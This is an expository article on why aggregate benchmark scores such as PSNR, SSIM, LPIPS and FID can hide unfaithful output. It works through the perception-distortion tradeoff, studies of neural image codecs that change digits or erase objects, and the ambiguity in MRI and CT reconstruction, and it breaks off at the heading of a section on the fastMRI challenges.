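# Benchmark Scores as Evidence That Learned Systems Are Faithful and Safe

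## What a benchmark score measures and how it can mislead

A benchmark is a fixed collection of test cases and a rule for scoring what a system does on them. Developers of learned systems, meaning programs whose behaviour comes from training on data, use benchmarks to compare one version with the next and to decide when a system is good enough to release. The result is usually an aggregate score, a single number that averages or otherwise combines the system's results over the whole test set. Image compressors, MRI software, weather models, speech transcribers, driving systems and chatbots are all scored this way. But the people who rely on these systems mostly want to know whether the output is faithful, which means that it preserves what the source shows or says in the respects that matter for its use, and whether acting on it is safe. An aggregate score can be weak or strong evidence of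 this, depending on how the score works. How scores work is easiest to see with images, because image scores are short formulas and researchers have proved theorems about them.

Two programs each try to restore a degraded copy of a photograph. The original has one million pixels and shows a parked car with a number plate that ends in a 3. Program A returns a picture that is slightly soft all over, with the 3 still legible. Program B returns a picture that is crisp down to the grain of the tarmac, but the plate ends in an 8. Someone trying to trace the car would reject B's picture if they knew the digit was wrong, but they couldn't tell from the picture because nothing about the 8 looks doubtful. Different scores could rank the two pictures differently, but most of the common ones would probably rank B's higher.

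### What the common image scores compare

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared differences between corresponding pixels in two pictures. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the same comparison on a logarithmic scale, in decibels, where higher is better.

$$\text{MSE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{PSNR}=10\,\log_{10}\frac{\text{MAX}^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

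$x$ is the true image, $\hat{x}$ is the restored one, $n$ is the number of pixels, and MAX is the largest value a pixel can take, which is 255 in an 8-bit image. Doubling the MSE lowers the PSNR by about 3 dB.

Suppose program A is off by 5 grey levels at every pixel. Its MSE is 25 and its PSNR is 34.2 dB. Program B gets every pixel right except for 40, which flip between black and white and turn the 3 on the number plate into an 8. Its MSE is 40 × 255² divided by a million pixels, or 2.6, and its PSNR is 44.0 dB, nearly 10 dB better than A's even though B gets the number plate wrong.

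The structural similarity index (SSIM), which Wang, Bovik, Sheikh and Simoncelli published in 2004, compares brightness, contrast and pattern inside small windows and then averages over the windows. For one window, with means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{x\hat{x}}$, it is

$$\text{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{\hat{x}}+C_1)(2\sigma_{x\hat{x}}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_{\hat{x}}^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{\hat{x}}^2+C_2)}$$

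where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that keep the fraction stable. A value of 1 is a perfect match.

Both PSNR and SSIM are fairly poor predictors of what people see. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, point out that blurring greatly changes how a picture looks but adds very little squared error. Their alternative, learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), passes both pictures through a neural network, usually one trained to recognise objects, which turns each picture into layers of numerical features. LPIPS takes the weighted squared difference of the features at each position, averages over positions and adds up the layers. To test such measures, the team showed people a 64-by-64-pixel patch and two distorted versions of it, and asked which version was closer to the original. Squared error agreed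 with the human choices 63.2% of the time and SSIM 63.1%. Features from three standard networks, before any tuning on the human judgments, agreed between 67.0% and 68.9% of the time. People agreed with one another only 73.9% of the time, so the ceiling for any measure is low.

LPIPS better predicts how people judge a tiny image patch after looking at it for about three seconds. Zhang and colleagues chose small patches partly so that the meaning of the picture would not affect the judgment, which was sensible for their purpose. A good LPIPS value is therefore little evidence that a number plate still has the right number on it.

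MSE, PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS are all distortion metrics: they score how far an output lies from its own reference. A realism metric scores how closely the outputs as a group resemble real examples, whether or not each one is correct. The standard one for images is the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced to evaluate image generators. It passes a set of real images and a set of generated ones through a recognition network called Inception, fits a Gaussian (a multidimensional bell curve) to each cloud of features, and measures the distance between the two Gaussians:

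$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\text{Tr}(\Sigma_r)+\text{Tr}(\Sigma_g)-2\,\text{Tr}\big((\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

The $\mu$ terms are the average features of the real and generated sets, and the $\Sigma$ terms describe how the features spread around those averages. A lower distance is better. When Heusel and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise, blur, black rectangles or swirls to a set of images, the distance rose steadily, as one would hope.

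However, the FID formula does not pair outputs with their sources. If restoration software in a hospital gave every patient somebody else's scan, the FID of the whole batch would be the same. FID is also an unreliable guide to how good single images look. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, found that when the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 runs for more refinement steps, its pictures do better on ImageReward, a score for individual images, but FID against a standard photo collection gets worse. Two thirds of the worsening lay along one of the 2,048 directions in the feature space, a direction that Lee and Kim associate with simple composition. The generator was drifting towards pictures of one tidy object, while the reference photographs were more cluttered.

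### Why squared error rewards smoothing

Suppose the degraded input $y$ is compatible with several different truths. If the program answers $a$, its expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(X-a)^2\mid y]=\text{Var}(X\mid y)+\left(a-\mathbb{E}[X\mid y]\right)^2$$

The program cannot change the variance. The remaining part is zero when $a$ equals the conditional mean, which is the average of all possible truths, each weighted by its probability given the input. No other answer has a lower expected squared error. For a picture, this average is usually blurry, because averaging several sharp pictures with edges in different places leaves no sharp edge anywhere. In weather forecasts, the same averaging appears as missing energy at small scales. A developer should therefore expect any system that does very well on this score to smooth its output, meaning that it leaves out or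 weakens uncertain detail.

The simplest example is a single pixel whose true value is +1 or −1, with equal probability given the input. An answer of $a$ has an expected squared error of ½(1 − a)² + ½(−1 − a)², which simplifies to 1 + a². The best answer is therefore 0, with an error of 1, even though 0 is a grey that never occurs in a real image. A program that draws +1 or −1 at random produces realistic values, but its expected error is 2, twice as high, because half the time it matches the truth and half the time it misses by 2, which gives a squared error of 4.

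Changing the distortion metric does not remove the difficulty. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, made a picture from a hundred small images, mostly handwritten digits with some blanks, added noise, and computed the best possible restoration. Under squared error, the digits came back blurred. They then switched to a score that counts 0 for an exact match and 1 for anything else. The best answer under that score is the most probable original, so the blur disappeared. But as the noise grew, more digits came back as blanks. A blank had a prior probability of 1 in 11, while any particular digit image had 1 in 59,400, so once noise obscured a digit, a blank was the most probable original. Sharp output can omit content just as blurred output does, and the omission is harder to notice.

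### The perception-distortion tradeoff

Blau and Michaeli turned this observation into a theorem. They describe a restoration program by its average distortion, under any metric, and its realism gap, the distance between the distribution of its outputs and the distribution of real images. If the gap is measured as total variation distance, *d*, an ideal judge shown one image that is equally likely to be real or restored will identify which it is with probability ½ + ½*d*, which is no better than chance when *d* = 0.

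Now let P(D) be the smallest realism gap that any program can reach while keeping its average distortion at or below D. The theorem is that P(D) never rises as D grows, and that its curve is convex. The argument is short:

1. Relaxing the limit on distortion keeps every program that already qualified and may admit new ones, so the best available realism can only improve or stay the same.
2. Take two programs on the curve and, for each input, toss a weighted coin to decide which one runs. The distortion of the mixture is the weighted average of the two distortions. Its realism gap is at most the weighted average of the two gaps, provided the distance between distributions is convex, as the usual ones are. The curve therefore lies on or below the straight line between any two of its points.

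Neither step uses any property of the distortion metric, so the result covers SSIM and network-based scores as well as squared error. On its own, the result would allow a flat curve, with no conflict between low distortion and realism. A companion theorem shows that, when the input does not determine the truth and only one answer has the lowest distortion, some arbitrarily small change in the data will make that answer less than perfectly realistic, even if it was perfectly realistic before. The lowest-distortion answer may therefore be realistic on one data set, but a developer cannot rely on any metric to make it realistic on every data set.

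Perfect realism requires at most twice the lowest attainable MSE, a loss of at most about 3 dB in PSNR. A program can achieve it within that limit by drawing its answer at random from the truths that the input allows, in proportion to their probability. Given the input, the truth and the draw are then independent samples from the same distribution, so their expected squared difference is twice the variance. The two-valued pixel reaches the limit, with an MSE of 1 for the grey answer and 2 for the random one.

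Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, worked out the whole curve for squared error when the Wasserstein-2 distance measures realism. This distance is, roughly, how far one has to move the outputs to turn them into the real distribution. In the notation of *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026), a recent paper on moving along the curve,

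$$D(P)=D^*+\left(\max\{P^*-P,\,0\}\right)^2$$

where $D^*$ is the error of the conditional mean, $P^*$ is its realism gap and $P$ is the gap one is willing to accept. For the two-valued pixel both $D^*$ and $P^*$ equal 1. Answering +0.5 or −0.5 at random closes half the gap and raises the error to 1.25, and closing the other half costs a further 0.75. The last stretch towards perfect realism is the expensive one, and some developers aim for it on purpose. *Efficient Image Restoration via Latent Consistency Flow Matching* (2025) sets its goal as the lowest average distortion among programs with perfect realism.

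Working systems show roughly this tradeoff. Blau and Michaeli plotted the realism of 16 programs that enlarge photographs fourfold against each of six distortion metrics. In every plot, no program scored well on both. The most realistic programs had a root-mean-square error nearly √2 times that of the most accurate ones, which is close to the factor of two in MSE. Blau and Michaeli recommended reporting a distortion metric and a realism metric together. Even that pair may not cover what a user needs, since Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019) proved in *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* that distortion, the realism gap and the error rate of a classifier working on the restored image cannot all be minimized at once.

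### The price of perfect realism

The perception-distortion tradeoff concerns how large the errors are. Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, wanted a result closer to invented detail, plausible content that the source does not support, which many papers call hallucination. So they measured how unpredictable the errors are. Their measure is entropy power. For a quantity with $d$ dimensions and differential entropy $h$, a standard measure of how spread out its distribution is,

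$$N=\frac{1}{2\pi e}\,e^{2h/d}$$

and for a single variable with a bell-curve distribution this is simply the variance. The inherent uncertainty of a restoration problem is the entropy power of the truth given the input, $N(X\mid Y)$. It stands for what the degradation destroyed and no program can recover.

The central result is that a program with perfect realism has errors whose entropy power is at least twice the inherent uncertainty. The proof uses a classical inequality, by which the entropy power of the sum or difference of two independent quantities is at least the sum of their entropy powers. The program has access only to the input, so once the input is fixed, its output is independent of the truth. Perfect realism means that the output has the same distribution as the truth, and hence the same entropy power. The error is the difference between the two, so its entropy power is at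 least $N(X\mid Y)+N(X\mid Y)$, which is twice the inherent uncertainty. As the realism requirement is loosened, the factor in the lower bound falls from 2 towards 1.

Several assumptions sit underneath:

- The quantities are continuous, with probability densities and finite entropies. The two-valued pixel falls outside the theorem, and its doubling from 1 to 2 is an instance of the squared-error result instead.
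- The output depends on the truth only through the input.
- The judge of realism sees the degraded input next to the restored picture. This is stricter than the test that Blau and Michaeli use, which a program could pass by ignoring its input and returning unrelated real photographs.
- The sliding factor holds for one particular distance between distributions, the Rényi divergence of order ½. Cohen and colleagues conjecture that other distances give the same general form.

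How much the theorem proves about hallucination is debatable. Entropy power measures spread, and a program can be consistently wrong without adding any. If a program always returns the same output for the same input, its error uncertainty equals the inherent uncertainty, which is the lowest possible value, even if it prints an 8 on every number plate. A low value therefore doesn't show that a program is faithful. The theorem does show that where the input leaves room for doubt, a program whose outputs pass for real has to fill in details that vary independently of the truth, which raises its error uncertainty.

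The experiments are suggestive but have some limits. Nobody can reliably estimate the entropy of whole images, so Cohen and colleagues mainly used an upper bound computed from the covariance of the errors. Among programs that enlarge photographs, this bound varied severalfold and tended to be higher for those with more realistic output. The trend was the same among models that fill in a missing part of a picture, but the bound varied by only about 3%.

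### Where the theorems stop

All of these results concern inputs that do not determine the answer. Blau and Michaeli restrict theirs to degradations that nobody can fully undo. In the framework of Cohen and colleagues, the inherent uncertainty is zero when the input determines the truth. Twice that uncertainty is then also zero, so a restoration can be both faithful and realistic.

Most practical cases lie in between. In a version of the pixel example where the input is a good clue, +1 has a probability of 0.9 for half of the inputs, and −1 does for the other half. The conditional mean is now +0.8 or −0.8, with an error of 0.36. Always picking the likelier value has an error of 0.40, and because +1 and −1 come out equally often, the set of outputs looks perfectly real. This kind of realism adds only 0.04 to the error, compared with 1 in the original example. But a judge who also sees the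 inputs would notice that the less likely value never turns up. To satisfy that judge, the program has to draw at random, choosing the likelier value 90% of the time. Its error is then 0.72, twice that of the conditional mean, and it is wrong 18% of the time, compared with 10% for the program that always picks the likelier value.

So if the 3 was legible in the degraded photograph, the theorems don't explain why the program produced an 8. The error comes from the program or its training, and a better program could remove it without losing sharpness. The bounds also matter little for a system that is far from them. Blau and Michaeli found that such a system can improve distortion and perceived quality together, and that improving one worsens the other only near the bounds. A developer who blames the tradeoff for a particular invented detail would need to show that the input was ambiguous at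 that spot.

### How an average dilutes a serious error

The number plate example also shows a weakness unrelated to ambiguity. Where the program is uncertain, a blur has a lower expected squared error than a guess, yet the crisp, wrong picture got the better score by a wide margin. This happened because an error affects an average in proportion to how often it occurs and how large it is in the units of the score, regardless of the harm it does. Somebody needed the forty pixels that were wrong, but they were so few out of a million that they barely affected the score.

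Averaging over the test set dilutes the mistake further. If a program with a typical MSE of 25 makes one such mistake in every thousand pictures, its average MSE rises by 0.0026, and the corresponding PSNR falls by less than a thousandth of a decibel. SSIM and LPIPS also dilute such a mistake, because SSIM averages over windows and LPIPS over positions. In FID, one bad picture among 50,000 has a weight of 1/50,000 in the average features.

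Averages can also hide changes that cancel out. In the case Lee and Kim analyzed, the roughly 440 leading directions of the feature space together raised FID by 1.62 times the net increase, and the remaining directions lowered it by 0.62 times that increase.

The same problems arise in systems that don't work with images. Suppose a system for answering questions about medicines gets 9,900 out of 10,000 test questions right, and all 100 errors are harmless. A serious error that occurs once in 100,000 questions will probably not appear in a test set of that size. Even when serious errors do appear, the score can rise as the system becomes more dangerous. An update that fixes 50 of the harmless errors but introduces ten fatal doses raises accuracy from 99.0% to 99.4%.

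## Image compression that changes what a picture shows

The wrong digit on the number plate has a real precedent. In 2013 the computer scientist David Kriesel showed that Xerox office machines, which used no machine learning, were changing numbers in scanned documents. Hofer explains in *The Role of Lossy Compression in Digital Image Forensics* (2026) that the machines shrank scanned files with a method called JBIG2, which cuts a page into small patches, such as single characters, and groups the ones that match. It stores one copy for each group and pastes that copy wherever a member of the group appeared. A bug in the machines' matching step sometimes grouped a 6 with an 8, so a 6 on the page came out as a clean 8, with no visible damage to the scan.

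A manufacturer can fix a matching bug, but Hofer argues that neural network compressors make the same kind of error without any bug, because they fill in parts of a picture from patterns learned in training.

### How a neural codec works

A codec consists of a program that turns an image into a file and another that turns the file back into an image. Lossy codecs discard some of the information to make the file smaller. In JPEG, the format that still dominates the web, engineers designed every step by hand. A neural codec hands most of the steps to networks trained on large numbers of photographs:

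1. The encoder, a neural network, turns the image into a compact grid of numbers called the latent representation.
2. The codec rounds these numbers, which discards small differences for good.
3. An entropy model, another network, estimates how probable each rounded value is. A lossless coding step then gives probable values short codes and improbable values long ones, so a predictable image makes a small file.
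4. The decoder, a third network, reads the rounded numbers and draws a picture that fits them.

Developers train the networks together to minimise a loss that adds up rate, distortion and realism. Aczel and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Conditional Hallucinations for Image Compression*, write it as

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,r(y)+d(x,x')+\beta\left(d_{\text{LPIPS}}(x,x')-\log D(x',y)\right)$$

averaged over the training images. Here $x$ is the original, $y$ the rounded latent representation and $x'$ the reconstruction. The rate $r(y)$ estimates the length of the file, and $d$ is the mean squared error. The bracket holds LPIPS, the network-based distortion metric, and a term from a discriminator $D$, a network that learns during training to tell real photographs from reconstructions. That term is small when $D$ rates the reconstruction as probably real. The weights $\lambda$ and $\beta$ set how much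 file size and realism count.

The discriminator rates a reconstruction using the latent representation but not the original image. If rounding has erased the difference between a 6 and an 8, either digit fits the latent representation and would look real, while a blend of the two would not. When $\beta$ is large, the decoder reaches a lower loss by drawing one digit crisply, even though guessing between them has a higher expected squared error than blending them. LPIPS uses the original, but one wrong digit barely changes the LPIPS score.

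The perception-distortion tradeoff applies here too, but the sender still has the original image. The codec created the ambiguity by dropping the digit to save bits, and a slightly larger file could have kept the digit.

### Errors that change the meaning

Hofer and Böhme (2024) named these errors in *A Taxonomy of Miscompressions*. A miscompression occurs when a person would describe the relevant part of a picture differently after seeing the reconstruction instead of the original. They ran images from three standard test collections through five neural codecs and inspected the reconstructions of 552 images by eye. All five codecs produced miscompressions. Most of the published examples come from HiFiC, which uses a decoder trained against a discriminator, and from CDC, whose decoder is a diffusion model, which starts from noise and refines it into a picture.

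In one photograph, HiFiC turned the number 2264-7668 into 2254-7664. The digits were easy to read, and Google's text-recognition software also read the wrong number. In a JPEG file of the same size, the digits were barely legible, so a reader had reason not to rely on them.

The taxonomy sorts miscompressions by what happened to the image signal:

- **Amplitude.** Brightness, colour or fine contrast changes. A car's brake lights went out, a cross vanished from a church tower, and the people in a park disappeared.
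- **Geometry.** Parts of the picture shift, bend or rotate. A face in profile pointed in a different direction, and a leaf came to look like a crack in the floor.
- **Shape.** An outline changes. The 8 on a camera lens became a 6, and arrow-shaped traffic lights became round ones, which would normally let drivers proceed in any direction.

A separate flag marks changes to symbols, such as digits, traffic signs and wedding rings, where a tiny alteration can completely change the meaning. Many of the amplitude errors are omissions, so the term covers smoothing as well as invented detail. In all the examples, the rest of the picture looks sound, so a viewer has little reason to suspect the detail that changed.

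### How often miscompressions occur

Because a collection of examples cannot show how common the problem is, Hofer and Böhme (2025) built a dataset called SCLIC in *Challenging Cases of Neural Image Compression*. They started with 2,491 uncompressed images and kept 1,563 after removing those that seemed unlikely to be informative. They ran six codecs at a low and a high setting, targeting about 0.25 and 0.75 bits per pixel. They used HiFiC and the reference software for JPEG AI, a new standard, on all of the images, and each of the other four codecs on half of them.

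Three trained labellers then worked through the results over ten months, switching between original and reconstruction and drawing a box around each miscompression. The published data covers 10,828 reconstructions of 1,363 source images and contains 18,019 boxes. For each possible error, the labellers followed a decision tree:

1. Has an object appeared, disappeared or changed? If not, they drew no box.
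2. Does the object carry meaning? A ring missing from a finger counts, but a slightly darker tree in a forest does not.
3. Does the reconstruction contain any sign that something changed? If there is none, they drew a box.
4. If there is a sign, would a viewer expect this change from the quality of the surrounding area? They drew a box only if the answer was no.

The tree excludes damage that viewers can see and allow for. A number plate that compression makes unreadable may count if the rest of the picture is sharp, but not if the whole picture is blurry.

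| Codec | Trained to reduce | Bits per pixel, low | Images with an error, low | Bits per pixel, high | Images with an error, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior, version 1 | Squared error | 0.27 | 47.4% | 1.08 | 3.2% |
| Hyperprior, version 2 | MS-SSIM error | 0.25 | 53.6% | 0.74 | 15.2% |
| HiFiC | Squared error, LPIPS, discriminator term | 0.15 | 69.2% | 0.44 | 23.9% |
| STF | Squared error | 0.26 | 62.8% | 0.52 | 25.7% |
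| CDC | Squared error, LPIPS | 0.25 | 49.4% | 0.63 | 20.1% |
| JPEG AI | Squared error, MS-SSIM error | 0.26 | 64.5% | 0.76 | 16.5% |

MS-SSIM is a version of SSIM that compares images at several scales. Across all codecs combined, about 60% of the reconstructions at the low setting and about 18% at the high setting had at least one miscompression. The errors were small. At the low setting, the average box was 41 to 54 pixels on a side, depending on the codec.

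Hofer and Böhme warn against using the table to rank the methods. HiFiC has the highest error rate at the low setting, but it used little more than half as many bits as the others. In her dissertation, Hofer attributes the gap between the two Hyperprior versions at the high setting (3.2% against 15.2%) to the metric used in training. But the version with fewer errors used nearly one and a half times as many bits, and the two versions compressed different halves of the image set, so these figures don't isolate the metric's effect.

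The table shows that a heavy realism weight is not the only cause. STF and the first Hyperprior version were trained on squared error alone, with no realism term, but at the low setting they still changed the meaning of 63% and 47% of the images, respectively. When the file has too few bits for a small object, a codec that smooths the image can erase the object cleanly enough to mislead a viewer.

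### What the error rates can support

These percentages describe a selected set of pictures. During prescreening, Hofer and Böhme removed 912 images, more than a third of the total. They dropped pictures with no people, symbols, vehicles, buildings or other man-made structures, or clear reflections and shadows, as well as close-ups of large objects without small details, in which they thought miscompressions very unlikely. This was a sensible use of the labellers' time, but it raises the error rate. If none of the removed images would have had an error, the pooled rates for the unscreened set would be about 38% at the low setting and 12% at the high one. The true rates for that set probably lie between these and the published ones. The rates for photographs on an ordinary phone are unknown, because the unscreened set was not a random sample of those either.

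Disagreement among the labellers adds more uncertainty. All three labelled the same 50 images as a check, and their agreement on whether an image contained any miscompression gave a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.43, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.62. Alpha compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{expected}}}$$

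The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Hofer and Böhme point out that values below 0.5 are common when people label meaning. But with agreement that low, the error rate depends heavily on how many labellers must agree. All three labellers found a miscompression in 24% of the 50 images, at least two did in 48%, and at least one did in 66%.

Each of the other images in the dataset had only one labeller, who was told to draw a box when unsure, which pushes the count up. But the labellers had no specialist knowledge and may have missed changes that a botanist or a building inspector would notice. The data is good evidence that miscompressions are common in detailed pictures at low bit rates and become rarer as the bit rate rises, but weak evidence for exactly how common they are.

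An average error rate can also hide that errors affect some groups more than others. Hofer and Böhme cite a study by Qiu and colleagues, which found that neural codecs tended to make African American faces look more Caucasian, while Caucasian faces largely kept their features.

### What a changed digit does to PSNR

Suppose a codec compresses a 12-megapixel photograph with a mean squared error of 20, which is a PSNR of 35.12 dB. Now suppose it also turns an 8 into a 6, and that this changes 200 pixels by 100 grey levels each. The added squared error is 200 × 100², or 2 million. Spread over 12 million pixels, it raises the mean squared error by 0.17:

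$$\Delta\text{PSNR}=-10\,\log_{10}\frac{20.17}{20}\approx-0.04\ \text{dB}$$

The score falls to 35.08 dB. It would fall by the same amount if the typical error per pixel rose from 4.47 to 4.49 grey levels across the whole picture, which no viewer would notice. The PSNR over the 200 altered pixels alone would be about 8 dB. A realism metric wouldn't detect the change either, because a crisp 6 looks as real as a crisp 8.

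### JPEG AI and the case for neural codecs

Neural compression became an official format in 2025, when the standards bodies published JPEG AI. *Subjective Visual Quality Assessment for High-Fidelity Learning-Based Image Compression* (Jenadeleh, Sneyers and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard's aim as a single compact file that serves both human viewers and computer-vision programs, with a royalty-free baseline. The standard fixes the decoder, including its network weights, but leaves encoder design to manufacturers, so two compliant products could preserve different details of the same photograph.

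Public surveillance and autonomous driving are prominent in the published motivation for JPEG AI. In their taxonomy paper, Hofer and Böhme object that neural compression is not ready for either, because the bandwidth saved does not justify the risk of wrongful convictions and fatal accidents. This is a judgment they make without accident data, which would be hard to obtain. As of February 2026, Hofer knew of no consumer device that used JPEG AI, although committee members had presented prototype phones. Other evidence on expert and machine use is mixed. Hofer cites studies in which neural compression made computer-vision programs less accurate, but also one by Cardenuto and colleagues, who found that it preserved the evidential value of scientific medical images as well as conventional compression did at the same bit rate.

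The case for these codecs is that their pictures look better at the same number of bits. Aczel and Wattenhofer write that viewers in user studies preferred HiFiC to its predecessors. Jenadeleh and colleagues write that JPEG AI compresses more efficiently than conventional codecs, and their own experiment supports part of that claim. They compressed five source images with JPEG AI at ten bit rates each and collected 96,200 responses from 459 people online. In each trial, a participant compared two compressed versions of a picture with the original and chose the more distorted one. Some trials made the distortion easier to see by enlarging the picture, doubling the pixel differences and flickering between the compressed version and the original.

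The responses confirmed that JPEG AI can produce pictures very close to the original at very low bit rates. Jenadeleh and colleagues plotted five conventional codecs for reference but did not aim to rank them, so the experiment does not establish how many bits JPEG AI saves. The experiment also did not measure changes in what a picture shows, because a participant who noticed an altered sign could report it only as more distortion.

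The experiment also tested 15 automatic image scores against the viewers' judgments. At a given level of visible distortion, most scores were better for JPEG AI pictures than for pictures from conventional codecs. CVVDP, the best-performing score overall, had a rank correlation of 0.96 with viewers' judgments across all six codecs but only 0.84 among the JPEG AI pictures. Jenadeleh and colleagues suggest that the scores' designers did not consider the artifacts of neural codecs. A developer who switches from a conventional codec to JPEG AI because of such a score may therefore overestimate the gain, even before checking for changed details.

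### How people interpret the changes

Whether miscompressions matter depends partly on what people make of them. Hofer and Böhme (2026), in *When the Codec Hallucinates*, tested this with 115 computer science undergraduates. Each student imagined having posted a photograph that somebody else then came across on another platform. The screen showed the original next to the version that the other person had received. Each student compared 12 pairs, in which the received version was

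- a miscompressed picture in six pairs,
- a JPEG in three,
- a neurally compressed picture without a miscompression in two, and
- an unchanged copy in one, as an attention check.

Students who saw a difference answered three questions about it on a six-point scale from "certainly not" to "certainly": whether it could cause a misunderstanding, whether it came from deliberate editing, and whether it came from uncontrolled distortion such as compression. In a regression that controlled for each student's habits and each scene's content, miscompression moved the average answer 0.98 steps towards "certainly" for misunderstanding and 0.99 steps for editing, but 0.71 steps towards "certainly not" for distortion. Ordinary JPEG compression had the opposite effect on all three questions, presumably because the students knew what JPEG damage looks like.

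The result on editing suggests that the codec's mistakes could also get the sender wrongly accused of tampering if a newspaper, an insurer or a court compares the received picture with the original.

Hofer and Böhme picked the 19 scenes by hand, and they acknowledge that a different selection could have made the effect much stronger or much weaker. A wind sock that lost its red colour, for example, worried the students no more than the control version of the same scene. Unlike ordinary recipients, the students could see the original and knew from the instructions that the two pictures differed. Even so, 15% saw no difference in a view of Paris from which people had vanished, and 36% saw none in a building whose open window shades now looked closed. People who see only the compressed picture, whom the study did not test, would presumably miss more.

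### Proposed remedies

A detector is best placed on the sender's device, where software can compare the reconstruction with the original and compress the image again with more bits if a detail has changed. For the taxonomy paper, Hofer and Böhme tried a simple test in which they asked ChatGPT to describe picture details before and after compression. Its descriptions reflected the loss of the cross on the church tower, but did not differ for a watch whose lit display had gone dark. They considered text recognition and other specialised programs more promising. Developers can now use the labelled examples in the SCLIC data to train a detector, but as of February 2026 Hofer knew of no reliable way to detect or prevent miscompressions. Detection is harder on the recipient's side, where general-purpose detectors of invented detail have to work without the original.

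Another option is to spend more bits on the regions that matter. JPEG AI already lets an encoder favour chosen regions, and Hofer and Böhme propose testing whether this prevents miscompressions. The lower error rates at the high setting suggest that it would help, but only up to a point, since roughly one reconstruction in five still had an error there. The encoder would also have to know in advance which regions matter, which is easier for faces and number plates than for a birthmark or a wedding ring.

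Aczel and Wattenhofer changed the realism weight instead of the number of bits. They collected 5,408 human choices between pictures from a codec trained on squared error and pictures from one trained with a discriminator. They then trained a classifier on these choices to predict which kind people will prefer for a given image. During codec training, they multiplied the realism weight $\beta$ by the classifier's prediction $w$. The prediction is low for images with text, small faces or straight lines, and high for grass, skin and cloth, where any plausible texture is acceptable.

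In 1,531 comparisons by 40 people, the resulting codec beat HiFiC at low, medium and high bit rates. Most of the advantage disappeared when Aczel and Wattenhofer fixed the weight at its average, so adapting it to the content evidently mattered. Their automatic scores showed no clear winner. This remedy is the most thoroughly tested, but the test measured which picture people preferred, and nobody counted changed digits or missing objects. The SCLIC figures for codecs without a realism term give some reason for caution, because a decoder that invents less can still leave things out.

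Warnings are the least tested idea. In the user-study paper, Hofer and Böhme suggest labelling every neurally compressed picture, since software cannot yet identify the ones with errors. Viewers would then know that some detail might be wrong, but not which. They also propose a button that fetches the picture as the sender saw it, and another that shows senders what recipients will get. The first button would need a server to keep a better copy for a while, which would use up some of the storage saved by compression. They have not tried any of these designs on users.

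The EU's AI Act may require some marking anyway. It requires providers to mark AI-generated content in machine-readable form but exempts systems that do not substantially alter the input or its meaning. Hofer and Böhme point out that it is unclear whether a codec that occasionally turns an 8 into a 6 would qualify.

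## MRI and CT images reconstructed from incomplete measurements

Software computes a hospital scanner's image from measurements, so there is no original image to check it against, as there is for a compressed photograph. In magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), each measurement gives the strength of one spatial frequency, a pattern of stripes with a certain width and direction, and adding up all the stripes produces the image. The scanner collects these frequencies line by line, and its hardware limits how fast it can do so, so the main way to shorten a scan is to collect fewer lines. A scan with a quarter of the lines is called fourfold accelerated. Computed tomography (CT) builds its image from X-rays taken from many directions, and taking fewer exposes the patient to less radiation.

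### Why the measurements do not settle the image

Both kinds of scan fit the same equation:

$$y=Ax+e$$

Here $x$ is the true image as a list of $n$ pixel values, $A$ is a matrix that describes what the scanner measures, $y$ holds the $m$ measurements and $e$ is noise. When $m$ is smaller than $n$, there are fewer equations than unknowns. The null space of $A$ is the set of all patterns $v$ for which $Av=0$, so these patterns have no effect on the measurements. Since $A(x+v)=Ax$, software can add any such pattern to the image, or remove it, without changing how well the image fits the data.

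Suppose an image has two pixels and the scanner measures only their sum, which is 10. The true image might be (5, 5), which is healthy tissue, or (7, 3), where the brighter pixel is a small lesion. The two differ by (2, −2), which adds up to zero and so lies in the null space. A reconstruction program could erase a real lesion by returning (5, 5) or add a false one by returning (7, 3). Checking the result against the measurement would not reveal either error, because the pixels add up to 10 in both cases.

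The program must choose based on its training data. If 95% of the training patients had (5, 5) and 5% had (7, 3), the answer with the lowest expected squared error is (5.1, 4.9), in which the lesion has a twentieth of its true contrast. A program designed for perfect realism would instead output (7, 3) at random 5% of the time, whether the patient is healthy or sick.

Many learned methods try to limit such errors by repeatedly comparing the image with the measurements. Maier, Kachelrieß and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Autoresearch for CT Reconstruction*, write one step of these methods in a form like this:

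$$x_{k+1}=x_k-\alpha A^{T}(Ax_k-y)+R(x_k)$$

The middle term corrects any disagreement with the data, and $R$ is a trained network that makes the image look more plausible. In the two-pixel example, the correction raises or lowers both pixels by the same amount, turning (8, 4) into (7, 3) and (6, 6) into (5, 5), so it never changes the difference between them. Whether the reconstructed image shows a lesion therefore depends entirely on the network and the starting image.

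Real scanners also measure some patterns so weakly that noise swamps them. Suppose a second sensor records a hundredth of the difference between the two pixels, so it reads 0.04 for (7, 3) and −0.04 for (3, 7). A program that gets both images right has to move each pixel by 4 when the reading changes by 0.08, so a little noise could put the lesion on the wrong side. A program that always returns (5, 5) is perfectly stable but misses every lesion. Gottschling and colleagues proved general theorems about this conflict between accuracy and stability. Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) summarise the theorems in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* as showing that higher performance makes hallucination more likely and that hallucinations have a non-zero probability. The second result still allows that probability to be tiny.

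### The fastMRI challenges

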